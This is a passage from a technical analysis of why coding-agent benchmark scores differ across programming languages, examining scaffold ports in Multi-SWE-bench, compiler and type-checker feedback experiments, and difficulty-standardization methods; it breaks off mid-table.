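### Porting three scaffolds

The most detailed record of these dependencies comes from 2025, when the *Multi-SWE-bench* team adapted Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands to seven more languages. The team rewrote the prompts in all three and kept compiled files out of the submitted diffs in the last two. The other changes were specific to each scaffold:

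| Scaffold | What the team changed or removed |
|---|---|
| Agentless (became MagentLess) | Replaced file skeletons with whole files; extracted functions and classes with Tree-sitter, a parser for many languages; kept only files with certain extensions in the repository listing; removed the patch-selection stage |
| SWE-agent (became MSWE-agent) | Shortened very long command output; fixed commands that crashed or never finished in some languages |
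| OpenHands (became MopenHands) | Fixed a bug that turned tab characters into spaces in diffs |

Patch selection was an important part of Agentless, which was built for Python. The scaffold writes several candidate patches, runs existing tests and newly written reproduction tests on each, and submits the best one. MagentLess, the multi-language version, omits this stage because running such tests across many languages was too cumbersome.

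The tab bug shows how a scaffold can favor Python by accident. A diff includes a few unchanged lines around each edit, and Git uses them to find the right place in the file. If the file has tabs and the diff has spaces, the lines don't match and Git rejects the patch. Python code is conventionally indented with spaces, so the bug would rarely affect it. Go's standard formatter indents with tabs, so a correct Go fix could fail before any test ran. The team fixed the bug by saving the diff to a file and reading it from there instead of copying it from the command's output.

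Some problems remained after the port. In certain TypeScript projects, including Material UI, the list of the repository's files was longer than the model's context, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so MagentLess couldn't locate the fault. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used an average of 248,000 input tokens per TypeScript task and 28,000 per Python task. In JavaScript, Tree-sitter often missed arrow functions, a compact and very common way of writing functions, so MagentLess couldn't show the model the code around a planned edit.

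Python runs also had scaffold failures. When a model issued several commands in one turn, the software ran only the last, so it sometimes submitted the work too early. The team also kept the original SWE-agent for Python, without the limit on long output. With SWE-agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o used 167,000 input tokens per Python task, but at most 55,000 per task in any other language. SWE-agent's Python and non-Python results therefore come from different versions of the software, and the difference may have lowered the Python scores.

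### How much the scaffold changed the scores

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 25 of 224 TypeScript tasks (11.16%) with the MSWE-agent scaffold and 5 (2.23%) with MopenHands. In Python, MopenHands scored higher, at 52.2% compared with 45.8% for MSWE-agent. The gap between Python and TypeScript was therefore 35 points with MSWE-agent and 50 with MopenHands.

It would be wrong to conclude that MopenHands is simply bad at TypeScript. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better there in MopenHands (11.61%) than in MSWE-agent (8.04%). Averaging the published rates over all nine models gives a steadier picture:

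| Average resolved rate over nine models (%) | Python | Java | TypeScript | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagentLess | 39.3 | 12.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| MSWE-agent | 19.3 | 13.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| MopenHands | 24.5 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 6.6 |

MagentLess has by far the best average in Python and the worst in C++. *Multi-SWE-bench* attributes this to a rigid workflow optimized for Python. Another possible reason is that MagentLess does relatively well on single-file fixes, which are enough for most of the Python tasks but not for many of the C++ tasks. In that case, its high Python average would come from the small size of the Python tasks rather than from the language.

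The choice of scaffold still affects scores for much stronger models. *LoLBench* gives agents 100 large development tasks, each based on a design proposal from an open-source project. On the Python tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 32.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 8.0% in the open-source OpenCode. The ranking reversed on the C and C++ tasks, where it scored 14.3% in OpenCode and 0% in Claude Code.

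These percentages come from very few tasks. The difference in Python is 8 of 25 tasks compared with 2, and the reversal in C and C++ comes from one task out of seven. The share of fail-to-pass tests that passed is a finer measure and shows the same pattern: 78.5% compared with 51.7% in Python, and 59.4% compared with 65.4% in C and C++. The Python label is also imprecise, because *LoLBench* assigns one language to each project, and 18 of the 25 Python tasks come from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, much of which is written in C. Claude Code's advantage on these tasks may therefore have little to do with support for Python.

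### Why similar averages can hide a bias

On SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, Li and colleagues found that success rates varied much more between models than between scaffolds. Average success was 29.6% in SWE-agent, 29.2% in Claude Code and 27.9% in OpenHands. The newer models apparently faced different tasks from the older ones, which could exaggerate the differences between models. But the finding holds without the newer models: among Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best and worst models are 7.5 points apart on average, while the best and worst scaffolds are 1.5 points apart. In *LoLBench*, results also varied more between models, about 2.6 times as much as between scaffolds, relative to the average.

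A small average difference between scaffolds doesn't rule out a language bias, though, because a scaffold that helps in some languages and hurts in others can come out even. Five models ran in both SWE-agent and Claude Code. Their average rates, calculated from the published results, are:

| Language | SWE-agent (%) | Claude Code (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 29.9 | 33.7 | +3.8 |
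| Java | 31.1 | 34.1 | +3.0 |
| JavaScript / TypeScript | 26.3 | 27.3 | +1.0 |
| Rust | 29.8 | 27.2 | −2.7 |
| C / C++ | 34.3 | 28.8 | −5.5 |
| C# | 30.8 | 24.0 | −6.8 |

Overall, Claude Code scores only 1.2 points lower than SWE-agent, but C# scores slightly higher than Go with SWE-agent and almost ten points lower than Go with Claude Code. Some of these differences could be chance. The benchmark has no Python tasks, so it can't show whether either scaffold favors Python.

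### Testing for scaffold bias

The way to test for this cause is to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks in each language, and then estimate the scaffold-by-language interaction. This is the amount by which the gap between two languages changes when the scaffold changes. In this invented example, one model attempts 100 tasks in each language:

| | Python | Rust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
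| Scaffold A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Scaffold B | 54% | 42% | 12 points |

interaction = (60 − 30) − (54 − 42) = 18 points

Switching from A to B removes 18 points of the 30-point gap, so those 18 points can't come from the model's knowledge of Rust alone. The other 12 may come from the tasks, the tests, the model or a bias that both scaffolds share. The result doesn't show which scaffold is biased, because A could favor Python or B could favor Rust.

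This test doesn't require the tasks in the two languages to be equally hard. Both scaffolds attempt the same Rust tasks, so if those tasks are harder, the extra difficulty lowers both Rust scores and largely cancels out. The effect of task differences doesn't cancel when one scaffold is better than the other at a certain kind of task, such as single-file fixes, and one language has more of them. Researchers can check for this by repeating the calculation on single-file fixes alone.

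Very low scores also make the size of an interaction depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. Switching Claude 3.7 Sonnet from MagentLess to MopenHands raised its score by 7.6 points in Python (from 44.6% to 52.2%) and 11.6 points in C++ (from 3.1% to 14.7%). The interaction, which is the difference between those gains, is only four points. But the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose by a factor of 1.4 in Python and 5.4 in C++. Odds are usually the better scale when the languages have very different success rates, and researchers should state which scale they use.

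Several models are necessary because a scaffold may suit one model and not another. Among the five models above, switching from SWE-agent to Claude Code raised Java scores relative to C and C++ by about 20 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 19 for GPT-5.2, 12 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered them by 8 for GPT-5.5. The results for the three older models suggest a real interaction between scaffold and language, but those for the two newer models don't. Newer models may depend less on the scaffold, or the different tasks may explain the change.

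Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because they combine the errors of four scores. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with 62 Java tasks and 48 C and C++ tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction is roughly 20 ± 24 points if one treats the four scores as independent. Comparing the two scaffolds task by task would narrow the interval, since both attempted the same tasks.

### Language-neutral agents

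Some developers try to avoid the problem by keeping language-specific code out of the scaffold. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fujitsu system that takes every issue through the same eight phases, from reproducing the bug to a final report. The system makes eight attempts, each producing a patch and its own tests, then runs all the tests on all the patches to choose one. This selection step resembles the stage that the *Multi-SWE-bench* team removed from Agentless. In Python, it raised the share of tasks resolved from an average of 67.7% for a single attempt to 75.2% in Fujitsu's own grading.

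With the small open model Qwen3.5-27B, the agent officially resolved 374 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (74.8%) and 41 of the 128 Java tasks in *Multi-SWE-bench* (32.0%). The agent worked similarly in both languages. Each phase's share of the model's messages differed by less than five percentage points, and the agent made a median of 490 model calls in Python and 529 in Java. Bahrami and colleagues conclude that the scaffold transfers between languages, but they do not claim that the model is equally fluent in both.

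The 43-point gap is also weak evidence about fluency, because it compares two different benchmarks. One project, logstash, supplies 38 of the Java tasks. Kozuchi solved none of them, and 32 of them weren't solved by any other listed system either. Without logstash, Kozuchi's Java rate would be 45.6%. Some Java failures also had causes that never appeared in Python, such as runs in which the grader produced no test results after the fix. Bahrami and colleagues call the agent unchanged, but they also credit a team with preparing tools for Java. They didn't test the agent with its phases or tools removed, so similar behavior in the two languages doesn't show that the scaffold helps equally in both.

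Kozuchi builds on mini-SWE-agent, which takes neutrality further by giving the model little more than a shell, the program that runs typed commands. A shell-only scaffold has no Python parser to fail on JavaScript and no built-in call to pytest. It can also resolve as many tasks as Claude Code. In *LoLBench*, Claude Opus 5 resolved 14% of all tasks with each, although mini-SWE-agent took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. A strict limit on time or money would probably have put mini-SWE-agent behind.

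A scaffold without these tools can still favor Python. Its prompt may describe a workflow that suits Python, and a fixed limit on command output may cut off a long C++ error log but leave a short Python one intact. With only a shell, the model also has to work out how to build and test each project, and agents on SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang often lacked that knowledge. This is an advantage for someone measuring what the model knows, because the score depends less on what the scaffold's developers chose to support. A company choosing an agent should test it in the scaffold its own developers will use, including any extras such as language-server tools.

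SWE-agent's mix of actions was very similar in successful and failed runs, which Kabir took as a sign that the model limited performance more than the scaffold did. This is some evidence, but all of those runs used the same scaffold, and a missing tool or an unsuitable prompt would affect successful and failed runs alike. Measuring how many failures a different scaffold would have prevented requires running it on the same tasks.

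## Feedback from compilers, type checkers and language servers

An agent working in Rust gets an error report whenever a build fails, whichever scaffold it runs in, while one working in untyped Python gets nothing comparable unless someone installs a type checker. This feedback is a mediator, so it is part of the language effect, and it can raise or lower a score.

### What each tool reports

A compiler checks code before any of it runs and won't produce a runnable program until the errors are fixed. In languages such as Go, Rust and Java, much of this checking concerns types, which are the kinds of value (a number, a piece of text, a list) that each variable and function accepts.

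A type checker can also be a separate program. Mypy and Pyrefly check Python code for values of the wrong type, partly by reading optional annotations, but Python will run the program even if they find errors. TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations and its own checker.

A language server provides information about code during editing, such as where a function is defined and which lines call it. Microsoft introduced the Language Server Protocol so that one server could work with many editors. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes how to give an agent a tool for getting the same information. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, argues that agents often guess at facts that compilers and language servers have already computed, because their output is designed for human programmers.

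### One changed function and three callers

Suppose an online shop has a function `price(item)`, and an issue asks for prices in several currencies. The agent changes the function to `price(item, currency)`. The checkout, invoice and yearly tax report functions all call it, but only the checkout function has a test.

If the shop's code is in Go and all four functions are in one package, the next build fails and the compiler reports that each of the three calls has too few arguments. The agent doesn't have to know about the callers beforehand, but it can't run any of the package's tests until it has fixed all three calls.

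In untyped Python, the file loads normally. The checkout test fails with an error that names the missing argument, and the agent fixes that call. The other two calls are also wrong, but they produce no error until someone sends an invoice or prepares the tax report.

| Check | Broken calls found in Go | Broken calls found in untyped Python |
|---|---|---|
| Building or loading the code | 3 | 0 |
| Running the one test | Impossible until the code builds | 1 |
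| Running a type checker | Part of the build | 0 to 3, depending on the checker and its settings |
| Asking a language server for callers | 3 | Usually 3 |

The type checker's result varies in Python because mypy skips the bodies of unannotated functions by default. None of these tools would help if the issue had asked for prices in cents instead of dollars, because every call would still have the right number and type of arguments. Only a test could show that the invoices were wrong by a factor of 100.

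The compiler also increases the penalty for an oversight. A Python agent that forgets the tax report can still resolve the task if no graded test runs that code. In Go, the same omission fails every test in the package because the package doesn't compile. Compiler checks therefore raise a Go score only if the agent builds the project and acts on the error messages before it submits.

### When an agent repeats the same error

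Feedback uses up turns when the agent can't work out how to use it. Xiang, He and colleagues (2026) tested four scaffolds on 500 Rust issues in *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents*, and traced the agents' compile errors to misunderstandings of the repository's structure and to Rust's strict rules about types and traits (sets of methods that different types can share). An agent that misreads the repository might call a method that a type doesn't have. The compiler rejects the call, but if the agent only guesses at another name, the next build can fail with the same error. Wu and colleagues found that agents working in unfamiliar languages repeatedly write code that doesn't compile.

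Most of the benefit of compiler feedback seems to come from the first few error messages. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi had 16 models write C programs and gave them up to five attempts, showing them the compiler's errors after each failure. For 14 of the 16 models, at least 92% of the programs that ever compiled did so by the third attempt. Under a tight step limit, an agent that keeps working on compile errors after that may have few steps left to fix the actual bug.

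### Experiments with and without error messages

The cleanest test of type feedback keeps the language fixed and changes only what the agent sees. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, used Shplait, a small teaching language that can run programs with its type checker switched off. They took ten correct programs, made six versions of each with a single type error, and asked an agent to repair them. In one condition, the agent saw only the failing tests. In the other three, it saw type errors, reported in more detail from one condition to the next, and then any test failures once the types were right. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B tried each program version ten times in each condition, for a total of 2,400 attempts.

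| Feedback (repairs that succeeded, %) | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test failures only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| The types and where they conflict | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| The types and all related locations | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

The most detailed messages raised Qwen's success rate by 19 points over tests alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only three points on the same programs, where it had little room to improve. When the researchers replaced every name in the programs with meaningless letters, the most detailed messages raised Haiku's success rate by seven points over tests alone, but the shortest lowered it by nine. A vague type error can therefore be less useful than a failing test that shows the actual and expected output.

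Haiku also read fewer tokens per attempt when it was given type errors, averaging about 8,700 compared with about 14,700 with tests alone. However, the attempts with type errors took somewhat longer.

The experiment favors type checkers, because every bug was a type error and the agent knew this from the prompt. In an issue-resolution task, the project normally builds before the agent edits it, so the compiler can only report mistakes in the agent's own changes, not the reported bug. Of the repairs that passed the type checker, 97.9% also passed all the tests, but Krishnamurthi and Flatt warn that this may only be because each program had one simple error.

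The C experiment by Kjellberg and colleagues shows that a large rise in the share of programs that compile can come with a much smaller rise in the share that work. On 699 tasks, access to the compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers then checked by hand what the programs for three tasks did. Of 48 programs in each condition, 12 were correct without the compiler and 16 with it. The gain and the sample are both small, and part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since models without the compiler had only one. A fairer control would have given those models five attempts without showing them any errors.

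Some compile failures in C happened because models returned no code or wrote the program in another language, most often Python. These failures had little to do with knowledge of C. Many models corrected the problem after seeing the compiler errors, so the feedback partly made up for a tendency to default to Python.

There is less evidence on how the benefit differs between languages. *PROBE* (2026) reports that compiler feedback helps most in languages with strict compilers, where first attempts often contain simple mistakes such as a missing import. Runtime errors and faulty logic were harder to fix. In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026), most small models gained three to four points when given compiler errors, but CodeGemma gained ten. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

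### Typed and untyped versions of the same language

Giving Python coding agents a type checker has had mixed results. *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), from the developers of the Pyrefly type checker, compared agents with and without it. On an internal benchmark with well-annotated code, the success rate rose from about 80% to 84%, and the agents took fewer steps. On SWE-bench Verified, where most projects have few annotations, the checker made no meaningful difference. Agents there often worked on type errors in neighboring code instead of the reported bug.

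The two benchmarks differed in models and checkers as well as annotations. The internal test used Claude Opus and an older checker, Pyre, while the SWE-bench test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 with Pyrefly. The contrasting results are consistent with the explanation that a checker needs annotations to be useful, but testing this directly would require adding annotations to the same projects and rerunning the same models.

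Results also depended on when and how the errors were delivered. Pyrefly got the best results by checking after every edit and sending the errors as a separate message. When the check ran only at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix anything. An agent working in a compiled language gets at least some of this feedback automatically, because it has to build the code before it can run a test.

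Writing the annotations takes work as well. Endoh (2026), in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a simplified version of the version-control program Git, 20 times per language. Three pairs compare a language with a typed counterpart:

| Version | Average time (seconds) | Average cost | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75 | $0.38 | 13 |
| Python with mypy's strict mode | 125 | $0.57 | 21 |
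| JavaScript | 81 | $0.39 | 13 |
| TypeScript | 133 | $0.62 | 24 |
| Ruby | 73 | $0.36 | 13 |
| Ruby with the Steep type checker | 187 | $0.84 | 37 |

The typed versions cost between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much. Every run in all six versions passed its tests, so the experiment can't show whether types help agents write correct code. The pass counts are also unreliable, because a wrong path in the test script made one test run a Go program in place of many of the others. The costs are specific to a new project, whereas an agent fixing a bug in an existing TypeScript codebase benefits from annotations that other people have written.

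Records from everyday work point slightly the other way. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that, in one company's codebase, fixes made up 48.4% of mainly Python commits and 41.7% of mainly TypeScript commits made with Claude Opus. With a locally run GLM model, the shares were 86.8% and 63.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two languages were used for different parts of the product, so the pattern may have nothing to do with types.

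### Language servers and text search

Agents can find a function's callers without a language server by searching for the function's name with a tool such as grep. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared the two approaches with three Claude models on small sets of tasks.

Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every call to five functions from the Python library `requests`. With grep, 24% of the calls it listed were wrong, often because the name appeared in a comment, while none were wrong with the language server. Both approaches found only about two-thirds of the real calls, and the language server approach used 19% more tokens.

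The language server's benefit depended on how distinctive the function names were. In remeda, a TypeScript library with distinctive names, grep made no false matches and the language server added nothing. In hono, a TypeScript framework with functions called `html` and `stream`, about half of the calls listed with grep were wrong, and the language server raised the combined score for accuracy and completeness from 0.45 to 0.70. Comparing only remeda with the Python library requests would have suggested that language servers help in Python but not in TypeScript. Naming habits come from the project rather than the language, so they are a confounder here.

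Language servers for the same language can differ in quality. For one Python function, one server found 5 references and another found 14. A server may also return only the definition until it has finished indexing the project.

The agent succeeded at renaming functions across several files every time with grep, 67% of the time with a language server that returned only line numbers, and 83% of the time with one that also returned the text of each line. But the remaining failures with the second server came from a rename in which the agent left the old name in a comment. Xu counted this as a failure, while a benchmark that only runs tests would have accepted it.

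When the models had both tools, they rarely used the language server to find the file that needed a fix (0 to 6% of searches), but they used it about half the time when listing callers. An experiment that only makes a tool available therefore measures something different from one that requires the agent to use it.

### Allowing only well-typed code

Another approach prevents type errors while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, a program checks each token the model proposes and rejects it if the code could no longer become valid. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this to types in TypeScript. If the model starts to pass a number to a function that takes text, the checker blocks the closing bracket but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

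"Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models" tested six open models on short TypeScript problems, blocking any token that would leave the program unable to type-check. Without this constraint, type errors made up 94% of compile errors. The constraint cut compile errors by more than half. In relative terms, the share of correct programs rose by 3.5% when models wrote code from a description and by 37% when they repaired code that didn't compile.

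Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same checker and models but found that it usually made the results worse. These are the results on HumanEval, one of the two problem sets that both studies used (the later results are for the least random sampling setting):

| Correct programs (%) | Mündler and colleagues: without → with constraint | Biagiola and colleagues: without → with constraint |
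|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 → 30.2 | 35.7 → 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 → 58.3 | 58.4 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 → 81.8 | 82.3 → 72.3 |

The studies differ in when they applied the constraint. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and used the constraint only to replace those that didn't. Since a program that doesn't compile always fails, this could hardly lower the score, and some of the gain may come from the second attempt. Biagiola and colleagues left the constraint on throughout. The checker covers only part of TypeScript, and it rejected 982 of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that the real compiler accepted. In one, the model tried to call `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows. The checker blocked the name, and the model called the unrelated function `isNaN` instead.

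The earlier study also gives a rough limit on how much compile errors can lower scores on short problems. Qwen2.5 32B's code failed to compile in 17 of 636 attempts on HumanEval, so fixing every compile error could have raised its score by at most 2.7 points. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the limit was 16 points. Compile errors may matter more in large repositories, where a change has to fit code in many other files.

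### What removing the feedback measures

Hiding compiler messages from a Rust agent measures how much those messages help in Rust. It doesn't measure the language effect, which requires a comparison with another language. In this invented example, an agent attempts the same problems in Python and Rust with different tools:

| Tools | Python | Rust | Rust minus Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| No type checker for Python, compiler messages hidden in Rust | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
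| No type checker for Python, compiler messages shown in Rust | 50% | 48% | −2 points |
| Type checker for Python, compiler messages shown in Rust | 54% | 48% | −6 points |

The second row is the total effect of using Rust with each language's usual tools. It is a 2-point deficit, because messages add 13 points in Rust to what would otherwise be a 15-point deficit. The first and third rows are controlled direct effects, with feedback either absent in both languages or present in both.

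The 15-point deficit is hard to interpret because the compiler still enforces its rules when its messages are hidden. The Rust agent has to satisfy every rule without learning which one it broke, while the Python agent never faced those rules. Krishnamurthi and Flatt avoided this problem by choosing a language that can run without its type checker, which most typed languages can't do safely. But they point out that their test-only condition both removed the type errors and replaced them with a different kind of message. The 19-point gain for Qwen therefore isn't purely the value of having types.

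A company choosing an agent needs the total effect, so it should leave each language its normal tools, including mypy if its Python projects already run it. A researcher asking whether a model understands Rust less well than Python has more reason to equalize the tools, but installing a type checker isn't enough when the Python code has no annotations. The researcher would also have to annotate the Python projects, or at least report how much of the code is annotated, and run the checker after each edit so that both agents receive the errors.

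## Comparing tasks of equal rated difficulty

If the tasks in one language are harder than those in another, researchers can compare only tasks of similar difficulty. They can do this without running any agents again, as long as someone has rated the difficulty of each task. The result depends heavily on how good the ratings are.

### Stratification and standardization

Stratification means dividing the tasks into groups, called strata, with the same rated difficulty, and comparing the languages within each group. Direct standardization combines the groups into one score, which estimates how an agent would have done in a language if that language's tasks had the same difficulty mix as a reference language:

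standardized rate = Σ<sub>s</sub> *w<sub>s</sub>* *r<sub>s</sub>*

*w<sub>s</sub>* is the share of the reference language's tasks that fall in stratum *s*, and *r<sub>s</sub>* is the agent's resolved rate on the other language's tasks in that stratum.

The hypothetical agent that was five points better in Rust than in Python at every difficulty level shows how this works. It resolved 85% of easy, 55% of medium and 25% of hard Rust tasks. The Python tasks were 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, so its standardized Rust rate is

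0.6 × 85 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.1 × 25 = 70%.

The agent's Python rate was 65%, so standardization recovers its true five-point advantage in Rust, even though its raw Rust score was 16 points below its Python score. This works because tasks with the same rating are equally hard in this example.

The expected success rates in *CVE-Factory* come from indirect standardization, which weights success rates from the whole benchmark by each language's task mix. This is useful when a language has too few tasks in some groups to give reliable rates of its own. But observed and expected totals can match closely even when success rates within groups differ greatly, as they do between JavaScript and Python for command injections.

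### How people rate difficulty

The Python ratings come from the project that produced SWE-bench Verified. In that project, 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 tasks, and three of them rated each task (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). In its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, OpenAI asked them to read the issue, the gold patch and the tests, then estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code.

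The table gives the four possible answers. The shares of tasks come from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), and the average patch sizes in SWE-bench Verified come from Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

| Estimated time | Example in the instructions | Share of the 1,699 tasks (%) | Average lines changed in Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 24.5 | 5 |
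| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 53.3 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function or editing several files | 19.4 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs research and over 100 changed lines | 2.8 | – |

Tasks with longer time estimates tend to have longer patches, but this is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. The raters could see the patches, and the examples encouraged them to treat large changes as slow.

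The ratings also leave out some kinds of difficulty. Raters were told to assume that the engineer had already spent a few hours learning the codebase, and that someone had clarified any issue too vague to solve. The question doesn't mention building the project or running its tests. Two tasks can therefore have the same rating even if one has a clear issue and a quick build while the other has an unclear issue and a slow build.

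*SWE-smith* (2025) reports that when three raters disagreed, the final label was the majority choice, or the median if there was no majority. *Multi-SWE-bench* used its own annotators for the other languages and merged the two longest of the four time groups, leaving three: up to 15 minutes (easy), 15 minutes to 1 hour (medium) and over 1 hour (hard).

Actual times can differ a lot from the estimates. The evaluation organization METR hired engineers to complete six tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Four were rated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain point out that six tasks are too few for strong conclusions and that nobody reported how well the engineers knew the projects. Underestimates would bias a comparison between languages only if raters underestimated by a larger factor in one language than in another.

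It is also unclear how well raters agree on difficulty. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured agreement in OpenAI's published annotations using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was just over 0.2 for issue clarity and 0.41 for test quality, well below the 0.67 they consider acceptable. Their own team of seven researchers agreed no better on 840 other Python tasks. They don't report agreement on OpenAI's time estimates, which came from the same raters as its other annotations.

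### Giving other languages Python's difficulty mix

*Multi-SWE-bench* reports resolved rates for each combination of language and difficulty, so its scores can be standardized. The example below uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in MopenHands. It illustrates the method but is weak evidence about current agents.

Of the 500 Python tasks, 194 are easy (38.8%), 261 are medium (52.2%) and 45 are hard (9.0%). For every other language, the calculation is

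standardized rate = 0.388 × easy rate + 0.522 × medium rate + 0.090 × hard rate.

The agent's Python score stays at 52.2%, which happens to equal the share of medium tasks. The standardized rates are approximate:

| Language | Raw rate (%) | Standardized rate (%) | Raw gap with Python (points) | Remaining gap (points) | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 21.9 | 30.7 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29% |
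| JavaScript | 5.1 | 15.9 | 47.1 | 36.3 | 23% |
| C++ | 14.7 | 20.6 | 37.5 | 31.6 | 16% |
| Go | 7.5 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 42.9 | 4% |
| Rust | 15.9 | 16.6 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 2% |
| TypeScript | 2.2 | 2.4 | 50.0 | 49.8 | Under 1% |

Rated difficulty accounts for between a sixth and three-tenths of the gap in Java, JavaScript and C++, and for almost none of it in Go, Rust and TypeScript. Comparing tasks of equal rated difficulty also moves JavaScript from fifth of the six languages to fourth, and puts it less than a point behind Rust instead of almost 11 points behind.

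A small change doesn't necessarily mean that a language's tasks are as easy as Python's. In TypeScript, the agent resolved only five of 224 tasks, and an agent that fails nearly everything at every difficulty level will score low under any mix. In Go and Rust, the difficulty mix may be close to Python's, or the agent's success may have depended little on rated difficulty. In the second case, the ratings can't be used to correct for difficulty.

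The score gaps that remain between languages when tasks have equal rated difficulty still include differences in tests, builds and scaffold support, along with any differences in difficulty that the ratings missed, so they are not estimates of the language effect.

### Ten easy JavaScript tasks

JavaScript has the largest change in the table, but that change depends on very few tasks. Only 10 of the 356 JavaScript tasks are rated easy, and standardization gives those 10 tasks 38.8% of the weight. Each one therefore counts for 3.9 points of the standardized rate, compared with 0.3 points of the raw rate. If the agent had resolved one fewer easy task, its standardized rate would be about 12%, and with one more it would be almost 20%.

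The uncertainty follows from the usual formula for a standardized rate:

standard error = √( Σ<sub>s</sub> *w<sub>s</sub>*² *r<sub>s</sub>*(1 − *r<sub>s</sub>*) / *n<sub>s</sub>* ),

where *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of tasks in the stratum and the rates are written as fractions. If the agent's true success rate on easy JavaScript tasks were 30%, those 10 tasks alone would contribute a standard error of 5.6 points, or a 95% margin of about 11 points either way. This is as large as the whole adjustment. The formula also treats tasks as independent, although many come from the same project.

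### When "easy" means different things

Different people rated the Python tasks and the tasks in other languages, and they may have judged "easy" differently. Patches for easy Python tasks average 5 lines in one file, while those for easy Rust tasks average 319 lines in 3.3 files. Patches for medium Rust tasks average 114 lines, more than twice the length of those for Python tasks rated at 1 to 4 hours.

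A few huge patches and some repetitive edits explain part of this. But a developer can make a repeated edit in seconds with search and replace, while an agent may spend many steps on it or miss an occurrence. A rating of human time would understate how hard such a task is for the agent. If the Rust annotators were also more willing to rate tasks easy, Rust's easy group would contain harder problems than Python's, and standardization would correct too little. This could be one reason the Rust score barely moves.

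Random errors in difficulty ratings leave part of the gap in place, even if the ratings are unbiased. In an invented example, an agent resolves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones in both Python and Rust. Of 100 tasks in each language, 80 are easy in Python and 20 in Rust.

| | Python | Rust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| Standardized, with perfect ratings | 68% | 68% | 0 points |
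| Standardized, with one task in five rated wrongly | 68% | 41.5% | 26.5 points |

With these errors, half of the Rust tasks rated easy are really hard, and half of the Python tasks rated hard are really easy. Standardization removes only about a quarter of the gap, even though the gap comes entirely from difficulty. The difference in difficulty mix is extreme in this example, but in general, when raters make random mistakes in both languages, some of the difference in difficulty remains after standardization and looks like a language effect.

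Using the same rater for every language would avoid differences in standards. *SWE-smith* trained a language model on the 1,699 Python annotations to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard based on each task's issue and gold patch. The model matched the human label on 75.3% of held-out tasks and was never wrong by more than one level.

Some evidence suggests that such a model gives sensible totals outside Python. *SWE-bench Multimodal* covers JavaScript projects and issues with images. Three annotators rated each of 100 of its tasks using OpenAI's time question, which gave 13% easy, 43% medium and 44% hard. The trained model rated about 11% of the benchmark's tasks easy, 52% medium and 37% hard, which is within the sampling error of the human figures. Similar totals don't show that the model and the annotators would agree on individual tasks. A model trained only on Python patches might also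 overestimate the difficulty of Java patches because they have more lines.

### Choosing the reference mix

When the gap between two sets of results varies with difficulty, the choice of reference mix can decide which one comes out ahead. *PAUSE* (2026) provides an example with two methods for guiding a coding agent, PAUSE and SICA. On SWE-bench Verified, SICA leads by 1.5 points on easy tasks and 5.4 on medium ones, while PAUSE leads by 8.9 points on hard ones. Applying three difficulty mixes to these differences gives:

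| Difficulty mix | Easy / medium / hard (%) | SICA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 39 / 52 / 9 | +2.6 |
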